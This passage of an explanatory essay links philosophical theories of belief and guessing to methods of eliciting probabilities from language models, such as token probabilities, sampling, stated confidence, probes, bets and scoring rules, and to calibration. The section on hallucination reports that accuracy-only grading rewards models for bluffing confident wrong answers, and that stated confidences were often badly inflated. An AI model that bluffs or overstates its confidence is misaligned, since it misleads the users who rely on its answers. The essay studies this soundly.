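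In the third study, 36 people read someone else's guess and judged which of two boxes that person had been looking at. Their judgements closely matched what one would infer from the guesses in the second study (correlation 0.81). They drew conclusions even from guesses that named all four colours, though such guesses are true whatever is in the box. The fourth study asked 98 people to compare numerical estimates after learning the right answer. Told that the United Nations has 193 members, 76% preferred the estimate "165 to 185" to "40 to 300", although only the second range includes 193. A model that balances accuracy against precision accounted for these preferences slightly better than the compression theory.

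These results are good evidence that when people guess, they care about more than being right, and that they respect the order of the probabilities. The results don't show whether people believe their guesses, because nobody asked the participants what they believed, and the sentence in the second study contained the word "probably".

Dorst and Mandelkern use their formula to explain a famous mistake about probability. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. Asked which was more probable, 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller", even though the shorter description can't be less probable. If the question is whether she is a bank teller and whether she is a feminist, there are four possible answers. The longer description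 rules out three of them, and the shorter one rules out two. If a bank teller like Linda has an 80% chance of being a feminist, the longer description is the better guess whenever *J* is above about 2.4. If this explanation is right, people who are asked for a probability sometimes instead judge how good a guess is.

### Reasoning with conditionals

One of Holguín's arguments for closure is that people come to think new things by reasoning from what they already think. In *A Puzzle About Weak Belief*, Pearson argues that this is hard to reconcile with beliefs about what will happen if something else does.

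Alice and Bob roll a fair six-sided die. Alice wins if it lands on 1 to 4, and Bob wins if it lands on 5 or 6. It seems fine to say, "I think Alice will win, but I think that if it lands above 3, Bob will." Alice's chance of winning is two in three, and so is Bob's if the die lands above 3. Together, these beliefs imply that the die won't land above 3, but nobody would conclude that from these odds.

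Holguín's original rule doesn't allow both beliefs in answer to one question. When the question is who will win, the best guess is Alice, but that doesn't imply that Bob will win if the die lands above 3, since Alice would win with a 4. When the question is who will win if the die lands above 3, the best guess doesn't imply that Alice will win.

One reply is that the two beliefs answer different questions. Pearson objects that people can express both together, and that they use conditional beliefs to answer other questions. A football fan may think that City will win if their star striker starts and that United will get a draw at best if he is injured, and conclude that United won't win either way. The fan couldn't combine these beliefs if each counted only as an answer to its own question.

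Another reply is to change the rule, so that people may believe "if this happens, she will win" when she is the most likely winner given that it happens. This allows both beliefs about Alice and Bob but gives up closure. Suppose the die has ten sides, and Alice wins on 1 to 3, Bob on 4 to 7 and Charlie on 8 to 10. If it lands on 5 or lower, Alice is the most likely winner, and if it lands above 5, Charlie is. The fan's style of reasoning leads to the conclusion that Bob will lose in both cases. But the rule also lets people believe that Bob will win, because he is the favourite, with a 40% chance.

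Pearson concludes that no theory can allow these weak beliefs in conditionals and keep closure, though there might be some way to explain away one or the other. Someone who holds the threshold view has already given up closure, so they might not mind. The puzzle is worse for Holguín, who counts closure among his theory's advantages.

### Guesses in the middle of an inquiry

It often helps to break a hard question into smaller ones. A detective who can't identify the murderer may start by asking whether it was the butler. In *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry*, Teague argues that this strategy makes sense only if our answers to the smaller questions have to fit our answer to the larger one.

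Best guesses don't have to fit in this way. If we ask about each of the four contestants in turn, the best guess each time is that the contestant will lose, even though one of them must win. Teague also points out that it sounds odd to say your best guess is that a student won't go to Yale, and then wonder whether he will go to Harvard, Stanford, NYU or Yale. The guess seems to rule out something the speaker is still considering.

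Holguín could again say that the questions are different. Teague replies that this may be convincing when someone asks them on separate occasions, but not when answering one is a step towards answering the other. If questions are sticky, as Dorst and Mandelkern suggest, the larger question might remain under consideration throughout. We would then say that A will win even when we consider A alone, and our answers would be consistent. But we would no longer be using the smaller question to help answer the larger one.

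It may be better to say that detectives shouldn't eliminate suspects by guessing. Crossing the butler off the list makes sense if he has a solid alibi, but not if he is merely more likely to be innocent than guilty. Holguín already accepts that people can't rely on weak beliefs when they make plans, and he could say the same about inquiries. But he also wants people to be able to reason from what they think, and it isn't clear how they could do that without relying on it.

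### What to add to the credences

On Dorst and Mandelkern's account, a person's credences, the question and *J* together determine their best guess, except when there are ties. Two models could have the same four credences and both be answering "Who will win?", but if *J* is 12 for the first and 5 for the second, the first believes that A will win and the second believes only that A or B will. On Jovićević's account, *t* has the same role. Both numbers represent a tolerance for the risk of being wrong, and neither is a credence.

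This tolerance would be hard to measure separately. We could work out a range for *J* from someone's guess about one contest, but Dorst and Mandelkern think *J* can change with the next question, so we couldn't safely use that range to predict another guess. Holguín doesn't think any such number determines which answer someone gives, because people with the same credences can choose different answers.

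If any of these views is right, we can't tell from the model's four percentages alone whether it believes that A will win, even if they are exactly its credences. We also need to know which question it is answering and how much risk of error it accepts. If it accepts enough risk, it believes that A will win when the question is who will win, but that A won't win when the question is whether A will win.

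## How a probability is obtained from a model

The previous sections took the model's credences as given, but researchers have to start from elicited probabilities. Different elicitation methods can produce different numbers for the same model and proposition. The table gives invented results for the contest.

| What researchers do | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the probability of each answer letter | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
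| Ask whether each answer is true | 45% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Ask ten times and count the answers | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask for percentages | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Let the model finish a story | 52% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
| Read the model's internal activity | 35% | – | – | – |
| Offer the model bets on A | 35–45% | – | – | – |

If we treated each figure as a credence and set the threshold for belief just above one half, the model would believe that A will win according to three of the methods but not according to the other four. The numbers are probabilities of different things, so this disagreement doesn't mean that any of the methods is wrong.

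### Token probabilities

An early large study of this subject, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and read the probability of each letter. For the contest, the prompt would list the contestants as options A to D and end with "Answer:". The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

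P(token) = e^(score of that token) ÷ (sum of e^score over all tokens).

Only the differences between scores matter. If A's score is about 1.1 higher than B's, A is three times as probable. Say the four letters get 0.54, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.09. The remaining 0.10 goes to tokens that aren't options, such as "The". The usual next step, which Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) use in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, is to divide each letter's probability by the total for all the letters:

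P(A) = 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 0.60.

The result is the probability that the next token is the letter A, given that it is one of the four letters. Because of the division by the total, the result doesn't show how often the model would have written something else. If each letter's probability were a tenth as large, A would still get 60%.

Reading token probabilities takes only one run of the model, but many companies don't give outsiders access to them. Kadavath and colleagues point out that the prompt also has to list the options, because otherwise the probability of one answer is divided among its different wordings.

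Researchers often adjust the probabilities by dividing every score by a number called the *temperature* before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the overconfidence of models trained on human feedback. In the contest, that temperature would lower A's probability from 60% to about 38%. The order of the contestants stays the same, but A drops below one half because of a temperature that the researchers chose by checking other answers.

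Without lettered options, an answer may take several tokens. If "David" has a probability of 0.4 and "Fincher" has 0.9 once "David" has been produced, the whole name has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Multiplying gives long answers very low probabilities, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, here √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6. The mean makes answers of different lengths comparable, but it is not the probability of any piece of text.

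Kim and Kang also kept each answer fixed and changed the text before it. Across five models and four sets of questions, the average score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. A similar problem arises when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that the model has typically settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning, which inflates that answer's probability. If the contest model has just written "so A is the best pick", the letter A might get 0.98, even if the model put A's chances at 40% in its reasoning.

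### Asking whether an answer is true

Researchers can instead show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability of "True". Kadavath and colleagues used this method, as did Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. If "True" gets 0.36 and "False" gets 0.44 when the proposed answer is A, then

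P(True) = 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.44) = 0.45.

The wording of the answer matters less here, because the model always replies with one of two tokens. The method also works for any proposition, not just for the options listed in a question. But each proposition needs its own query, and nothing ensures that the resulting probabilities are coherent. In the table, the four contestants' figures add up to 135%. Dividing by that total would give A yet another figure, 33%.

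P(True) is the probability that the model writes "True" after this question, so it is a kind of self-assessment when the proposed answer came from the model itself. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was usually close to 50% unless the prompt contained worked examples. Models also tended to find their own answers plausible, and they had no explicit way to tell their own text from someone else's. Results improved when the prompt first listed five answers that the model had given on different runs. In the contest, such a list would show the model B and C before it judged A.

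### Counting repeated answers

Suppose researchers ask a model "Who will win?" ten times. It might name A seven times, B twice and C once, with the replies for A worded as "A", "A will win" or "It'll be A". Counting replies with the same meaning together gives A a probability of 70%.

To calculate the probability of an answer from a model's replies, researchers have to decide which replies mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example in which a model asked for the capital of France has a 0.5 chance of writing "Paris", 0.4 of writing "It's Paris" and 0.1 of writing "London". The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of the strings that express it, so Paris gets 0.9.

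Kuhn and colleagues put two replies in the same group if a second, smaller model classifies each as following from the other. When they checked 300 replies by hand, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the classifier with a measure of distance between numerical representations of the replies. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes another simplification, which uses each group's share of the replies instead of adding up token probabilities, so the method works on models that only return text. With any of these procedures, someone still has to decide whether "Probably A" belongs in the same group as "A".

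Most of this work reports the *entropy* of the groups, which measures how widely the replies are spread:

entropy = −(sum of *p* × ln *p* over the groups).

In the Paris example, the entropy is 0.94 if we treat the three strings as different answers and 0.33 if we combine the two that mean Paris. In the contest it is 0.80, compared with 0 if every reply named the same contestant and 1.39 if the four were equally common. Entropy describes the model's answers to a whole question, so it would still be 0.80 if B had seven replies and A had two. To assess the proposition that A will win, we need A's share of the replies.

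The share of runs that give an answer estimates the probability that the model will give that answer if asked again. This may be very different from a credence. "A" is a reasonable best guess for someone whose credence in A is only 0.4, and a model that always gave its best guess would answer "A" every time. Counting is also slow and imprecise. An answer that the model gives on 10% of runs has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten runs, so D's 0% in the table is only weak evidence that the model never answers "D".

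Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, also tried rewording the question between runs, or adding a misleading hint, to see whether the answer changed. In another variant, they weighted each reply by the confidence stated in it. Suppose three replies are A with 45% confidence, A with 40% and B with 35%. The weighted share for A is (45 + 40) ÷ (45 + 40 + 35), or about 71%, although the highest stated confidence was 45%.

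### Stated probabilities

The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage. Lin and colleagues had to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to reply with one. They gave it arithmetic problems and used its success rate on each type of problem as the confidence it should state. If it usually failed at multiplying two-digit numbers, they trained it to state low confidence even when it correctly answered that 10 × 10 = 100.

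Later chat models could state probabilities without special training. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models for one or more guesses, each with the probability that it was correct. They hoped that considering alternatives would reduce overconfidence, as it does in people. The contest model gave its 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% in response to a request of this kind.

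Xiong and colleagues compared several other prompts. One asked the model to reason before answering, and another had it rate its answer in a separate conversation. A third asked for a confidence in each step of the reasoning, and the overall confidence was the product of these. Five steps at 90% give 59% and ten give 35%, so dividing the same argument into more steps can lower the overall confidence.

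A model can also give several estimates for a single proposition. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, describes a keen birdwatcher called Tomasz and asks how likely it is that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five estimates with weights, it gave 0.5% (weight 0.15), 1% (0.30), 2% (0.30), 3% (0.15) and 5% (0.10). The weighted average is 1.925%.

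The two requests give nearly the same probability here, but they don't always. In an experiment on problems with a known correct probability, asking for weights as well as estimates increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using the weights to calculate the average, instead of ignoring them, changed the error by only about 0.05 points. So asking for weights changed the estimates the models gave.

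Anyone with access to a chat window can get a stated probability from a model. The number is part of what the model writes about its answer, and is only as informative as that statement. Models also favour round numbers. In 2023 Xiong and colleagues found that stated probabilities were mostly multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, and Terranova and colleagues still found a preference for multiples of 5 in 2026. A stated 30% might therefore stand for anything from 28% to 32%. Rounding of this size could matter, because on the stability theory, moving one percentage point from C to B was enough to change what the contest model believed.

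### Words for probabilities

A model may say that A is "likely" to win instead of giving a number. Researchers then need a scale from outside the reply to convert the word into a probability. Tian and colleagues asked models to choose from a list of phrases running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and tried two scales. One came from a survey in which 123 people gave numbers for the phrases, so its probabilities represent how people understand the words. The other used each model's past success rate with a phrase. If 62% of the answers that a model called "likely" in a separate test were correct, "likely" counted as 62%.

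Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probabilities eleven phrases express, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people (*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*). The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people do. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. So if the contest model outputs "It's possible that A will win", A's chances are above one half by the models' average but below it by the human average. The human average may fit few speakers, since some people take "possible" to mean close to 0% and others close to 50%.

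Petridis and colleagues also gave models a number, asked for a matching word and then, in a new query, asked what number the word represented. Most models gave a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance.

Terranova and colleagues think a single number for each phrase is misleading. They asked seven to ten speakers of each of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that each expression might convey, then fitted a curve to these ranges. The English speakers' ranges averaged about 23 percentage points wide. Answers also differed between languages. For instance, Japanese speakers gave lower numbers to the most confident expressions than speakers of the other languages did.

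### Finishing a story

Another method uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible continuations of a text, without asking it a question. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (2024), Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues gave models a short text saying that a fair six-sided die had been cast and ending "The die lands on face". They took the probabilities of the tokens 1 to 6 coming next and scaled them to add up to 1. They call the result the model's *revealed belief* and contrast it with its *stated answer* to a multiple-choice question about the odds.

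The models' stated probabilities often differed from those in their completions. The larger models, which were among the best open models of May 2024, nearly always chose 1/6 as the probability of each face of a die, but their completions favoured face 1. In a random choice between "Left" and "Right", one model's completions favoured "Left" by more than the order of the options could explain. But the completions did better than the stated answers when the text gave partial information. For example, when the text said that the result was even, the odd faces got almost no probability in the completions.

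For the contest, the text might describe the four contestants and end "The winner was". If the model then gives the names A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.39, 0.18, 0.105 and 0.075, dividing each by their total of 0.75 gives 52%, 24%, 14% and 10%. Some of A's lead might come from being listed first, so researchers would need to repeat the test with the names in different orders.

This distribution is over how a text continues, so Mondal and colleagues' claim that it reflects the model's exact beliefs is too strong. If writers mention a die landing on 1 more often than on any other face, a model could represent the die as fair and still correctly predict that "1" is the most likely next word.

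### Probes

The methods so far use a model's outputs. A *probe* uses its internal activity, so researchers need access to the model's inner workings. A simple probe takes one of the lists of numbers that a layer produces for an answer such as "A will win", multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and converts the score into a probability:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)).

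A linear probe estimates the probability that a model's answer is correct from the model's internal activations. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts this score to a probability with the logistic function. A score of −0.62, for example, gives 0.35. The weights come from training on many answers that people or programs have labelled as correct or incorrect. Damani and colleagues trained a probe of this kind on the final layer of a model.

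Kadavath and colleagues had earlier trained an extra output to estimate whether a model could answer a question, without proposing a particular answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The trained model's estimate for an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame rose from 18% to 78% when a relevant Wikipedia article came before the question. Training also changed the rest of the model, so the estimate was not just a reading of activity that existed before training.

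An estimate like this applies to a question rather than a proposition. It also measures success at answering, which a model can achieve without much knowledge. Owain Evans pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three-quarters of the time by picking at random.

A probe's output is the estimated chance that an example with this internal activity has the label "correct". It therefore depends on who chose the labels and which examples the probe was trained on. Once trained, a probe takes little compute to run, but one trained on quiz answers may not work on the contest, where nobody yet knows which label is right.

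### Choices between bets

De Finetti defined a credence as a fair price. To apply the idea to a model, researchers could offer it a choice between two tickets. One pays a dollar if A wins, and the other pays a dollar with a known probability. If the model chooses the ticket on A when the other ticket has a 35% chance of paying, but chooses the other ticket when that chance is 45%, its choices fit a credence between 0.35 and 0.45. Further offers would narrow the range. Because both tickets have the same prize, it doesn't matter how much the model values a dollar. However, the model may never receive a dollar, and it may base its choice on the percentage it would have stated.

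Declining to answer can work like refusing a bet. The larger the penalty for a mistake, the more confident someone has to be to risk answering. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and declining earns nothing, they should answer only if their probability of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*). Researchers could estimate this probability for a model by changing the penalty and observing when the model starts to decline.

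Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used choices of this kind for a different purpose. They gave models four-option questions with a fifth option to decline, and took each model's confidence from token probabilities in an earlier run without that option. They then fitted a curve to the choices:

P(decline) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × confidence + *b*₂ × difficulty.

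The model is equally likely to answer or decline when *s* is 0. If *b*₀ is 4, *b*₁ is −8 and we ignore difficulty, this happens at a confidence of 0.5. So Kumaran and colleagues inferred the model's threshold for answering from its confidence. They told the model that "It's better to be safe than sorry" but didn't specify a penalty for mistakes. When we don't know the threshold, a refusal only shows that the model's confidence was below it.

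### Rewards for accurate probabilities

We can penalise a stated probability according to what happens, instead of offering bets one at a time. A *scoring rule* calculates the penalty, and it is *proper* if people minimise their expected penalty by reporting their actual credence. The best-known example is the *Brier score*, which is the squared error (*r* − *y*)², where *r* is the reported probability and *y* is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false.

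For someone with credence *c*, the penalty is (1 − *r*)² with probability *c* and *r*² with probability 1 − *c*. The expected penalty is therefore

*c*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *c*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*cr* + *c* = (*r* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*).

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The term before it is never negative, and it is zero only when *r* = *c*. So the expected penalty is lowest when the report equals the credence. For example, if the credence that A will win is 0.4, the expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting 40%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.40 for reporting 0%.

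Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between *r* and *y*, someone with a credence of 40% would have an expected penalty of 0.48 for reporting 40% and 0.40 for reporting 0%. Anyone with a credence below one half would do best to report 0%.

The Brier score is equivalent to a large set of bets. If people who report *r* must buy one-dollar tickets on A at every price below *r*, their profit averaged over all prices from 0 to 1 is *ry* − *r*²/2. Twice that is 2*ry* − *r*², which equals *y* − (*r* − *y*)², so the best report is the same as under the squared-error penalty. People who report too high a number buy some tickets above the fair price, and those who report too low a number miss some tickets below it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly derives a reward for training models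 by averaging over every level of risk at which a model might have to decide whether to answer.

This proof gives someone who wants a low penalty a reason to report honestly. Telling a model in a prompt that a Brier score will be applied doesn't give it that aim, and a poor report usually has no consequences for the model. The announcement might change the reply, as any instruction might, but the proof gives no reason to expect the new number to be closer to any credence the model has.

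Training on the score is different because it changes the model, making outputs with better scores more likely. Much training gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As *SanSi* (2026) points out, a model maximises this reward by putting all its probability on one option. The contest model would learn to answer "A" every time, and its reward would be the same whether its stated confidence was 40% or 100%.

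Damani and colleagues therefore subtract the Brier penalty from the reward for a correct answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². The expected reward is 0.16 for naming A with 40% confidence and 0.09 for naming B with 30%, so the model does best by naming the most likely answer and reporting its actual probability of being right.

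They also show that some proper scoring rules would fail here. The *logarithmic score* penalises a report *r* by −ln *r* if the proposition is true and −ln(1 − *r*) if it is false. With this penalty, naming A with 40% confidence has an expected reward of about −0.27. Naming someone who isn't in the contest, with 0% confidence, has a reward of exactly 0, so the model would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong.

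*ConfTuner* (2025) applies the Brier score to the tokens with which a model states its confidence. The training penalty sums the squared errors of all the possible tokens, such as "40" or "90", weighting each by the probability the model gives that token. The penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token closest to its true chance of answering correctly.

Training replaces *c*, the person's credence in the derivation, with how often answers of that kind are correct. A model could learn to write that frequency after its answers whether or not it has any credence in them.

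## How a model's answers relate to calibrated probabilities

A model can learn to write a probability after each answer, and that number can be useful whether or not it expresses a credence. If about 70% of the answers the model marks 70% are right, people can use that number to decide how much to rely on those answers. Calibration is a relation between a set of numbers and a set of outcomes, so researchers can measure it without deciding whether the model has credences.

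### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers collect many answers, sort them into *bins* by probability (50–59%, 60–69% and so on), and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average difference, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average probability − share right|.

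Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability of success for each and then tried to settle them. It settled nine of the 87 that remained after the researchers removed problems that were badly stated or already solved.

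| Stated probability | Problems | Average probability | Share solved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

The error is

ECE = (42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) ÷ 87 ≈ 0.513.

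The model's stated probabilities were too high in every bin, by about 51 percentage points on average. Part of this error may come from how the model chose the problems, because anyone who picks tasks whose chances of success look good will tend to pick ones whose chances they overrate.

The ECE also depends on how the probabilities are binned. If claims the model gives 61% come true 71% of the time, and equally many claims it gives 69% come true 59% of the time, a bin from 60% to 70% has an average probability of 65% and a success rate of 65%. The two errors cancel and the ECE is zero.

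### The forecaster who always says 30%

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a forecaster says "30%" every morning. All the forecasts fall in one bin, and their average matches the frequency of rain, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But because the forecast never changes, nobody can use it to work out which days are more likely to be rainy.

A better forecaster says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days. This forecaster is calibrated too. The Brier score, the average squared error, separates the two. If we group forecasts that give the same number, the score has three parts:

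Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

- *Calibration error* is the average squared difference between each forecast and the frequency of rain in its group.
- *Discrimination* is the average squared difference between the frequency in each group and the overall frequency.
- *Uncertainty* is the overall frequency times one minus itself, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

Both forecasters have a calibration error of zero. The one who always says 30% has a discrimination of zero and a score of 0.21. The other has a discrimination of 0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.12 and a better (lower) score of 0.09.

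For the conjectures, the five bins give a score of 0.267 − 0.010 + 0.093 = 0.350. Khaitan and colleagues report 0.351 because the probabilities within a bin weren't all the same. Saying 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. The model's probabilities still contained some information about which problems it would solve, with an *AUROC* of 0.714. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 when the probabilities don't help tell successes from failures and 1 when they rank them perfectly. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, but only five of the other 70.

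Even calibration and discrimination together don't show that the probability given for a particular case is right. Days given a 90% chance of rain might be an equal mix of days with a 99% chance and days with an 81% chance. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) points out that real data don't come with an exact probability for each case. It therefore uses artificial cases, written as short memos, whose probabilities follow from how the researchers generated them. Researchers can check a model's answer to each of these cases, but they can't check its 40% for a real contest in the same way.

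### Why a model answers when it is probably wrong

A model can name A as the winner while giving A only a 40% probability, and the way people grade models encourages this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, answering "A" has an expected score of 0.4, while declining scores 0. Answering has a higher expected score than declining however small the chance of being right.

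A penalty for mistakes changes this, since it is then worth answering only above a certain probability of being right. Test designers can set that level, the confidence target, at any number *t* below 1 by deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and answering "A" at 40% has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, which is worse than the 0 points for declining.

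Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models don't penalise wrong answers, and that this helps to explain *hallucinations*, the plausible falsehoods that models produce. They compare models to students who bluff in exams. A model that guesses when it is unsure gets a higher score than an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know", so developers who select and train models for high scores will favour guessing.

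*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong over three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. The paper also tests a simple remedy in which a model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. This lowered the share of right answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a one-point penalty for mistakes, however, the remedy raised the model's average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

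Guessing also has an earlier source, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It does best when its probabilities match how often things occur in that text. If its highest probabilities were too high overall, scaling them down would improve its predictions, so successful training should remove the mismatch. But a model that is calibrated in this sense can still produce falsehoods. If it has learned nothing about when someone's birthday is, it should give each date a probability of about 1/365, so whichever date it produces is almost certainly wrong. Kalai and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, a model at this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once.

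### Whether such answers are beliefs

Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The model does not seem to have even a weak belief about the date. On Holguín's account, people can rationally think that something improbable is true, but only if it is more probable than its rivals, and for a model with no information, no date is more probable than the others. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula is more permissive about ties, but with 365 equally likely dates, a single date is the best guess only if *J*, the value placed on being informative, is more than 2^365. The model's three different replies also suggest that it had not settled on any date.

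The answer "A" from a model that gives A a 40% chance of winning is a better candidate for a belief. A is the favourite, so the answer could express a weak belief, though not a strong one. On the threshold view, a model with that credence believes that A will lose. But when wrong answers carry no penalty, the answer shows very little about the model's credence, because "A" is the best answer for any model that ranks A first, whether it gives A 40% or 99%.

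A model might also have no belief behind its answer. The argument about grading explains which outputs training rewards, but it doesn't show that the model compares the chances of four contestants and picks the highest. Training could instead have produced a habit of giving a name whenever a question calls for one, and that habit would earn the same points.

Telling a model the penalty in advance makes its answers more informative about its confidence, because an answerer who understands the penalty should decline when its confidence is below the target. In their 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how much credit they would get for declining, at targets of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. The models declined more often as the target rose, but not often enough. At 75% and 90%, all four averaged below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining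 every question.

Newer models do much better on a related test by the company Artificial Analysis, which takes away a point for a wrong answer and so has a target of 50%. When the company first published *AA-Omniscience*, the best model scored 4.8 out of 100, and only three scored above zero. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67, with 79% of its answers right. It must have been wrong about 12% of the time and have declined, or answered only partly, about 9% of the time. It therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, that share is only 4%. Current models evidently differ a great deal in how readily they guess, so we can't assume that answers from two different models reflect the same confidence.

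### One answer, several measurements

Studies that compare stated probabilities with token probabilities disagree about which are better calibrated. Kim and Kang show that the choice of measurement could explain much of the disagreement. In their experiment that changed only the text before each answer, they also compared the answer's token probability with the probability the model had stated for it. The five models had 7 to 9 billion *parameters* (the numbers adjusted during training), and each answered four sets of questions.

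When the bare question preceded the answer, the calibration errors of the stated and token probabilities differed by 0.304 on average. Using the prompt that had originally produced the answer instead changed this difference by 0.287 on average, and in eight of the 20 combinations it reversed which method looked better calibrated. It also improved how well the token probabilities ranked the answers, raising their average AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757, while the stated probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.702 with either prompt. Kim and Kang found the same kind of shift in four larger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

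Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction, but the rule for marking answers also mattered. With the bare question as the prompt, requiring answers to match the reference exactly changed the difference in calibration error by 0.181 on average. A claim that a model's token probabilities are calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompt and the marking rule.

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) varied the prompt that produces the answer, giving small open models five versions of each prompt on five tests, with 500 questions for each combination. The most striking results are for five models on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question.

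| Model | Parameters | Share right | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.0 billion | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |

The stated probabilities were on average 60 to 78 percentage points above the share of right answers. They were also 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities for the same questions. If the stated and token probabilities both measured the same credence, at least one of them measured it very inaccurately.

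But the gap depends on the task. On the four easier tests, the stated probabilities were often at least as well calibrated as the token probabilities. Karmakar and Chatterjee also found that choosing whether to divide by the total probability of the answer letters changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average, which is more than the entire token-probability error of two of the models in the table.

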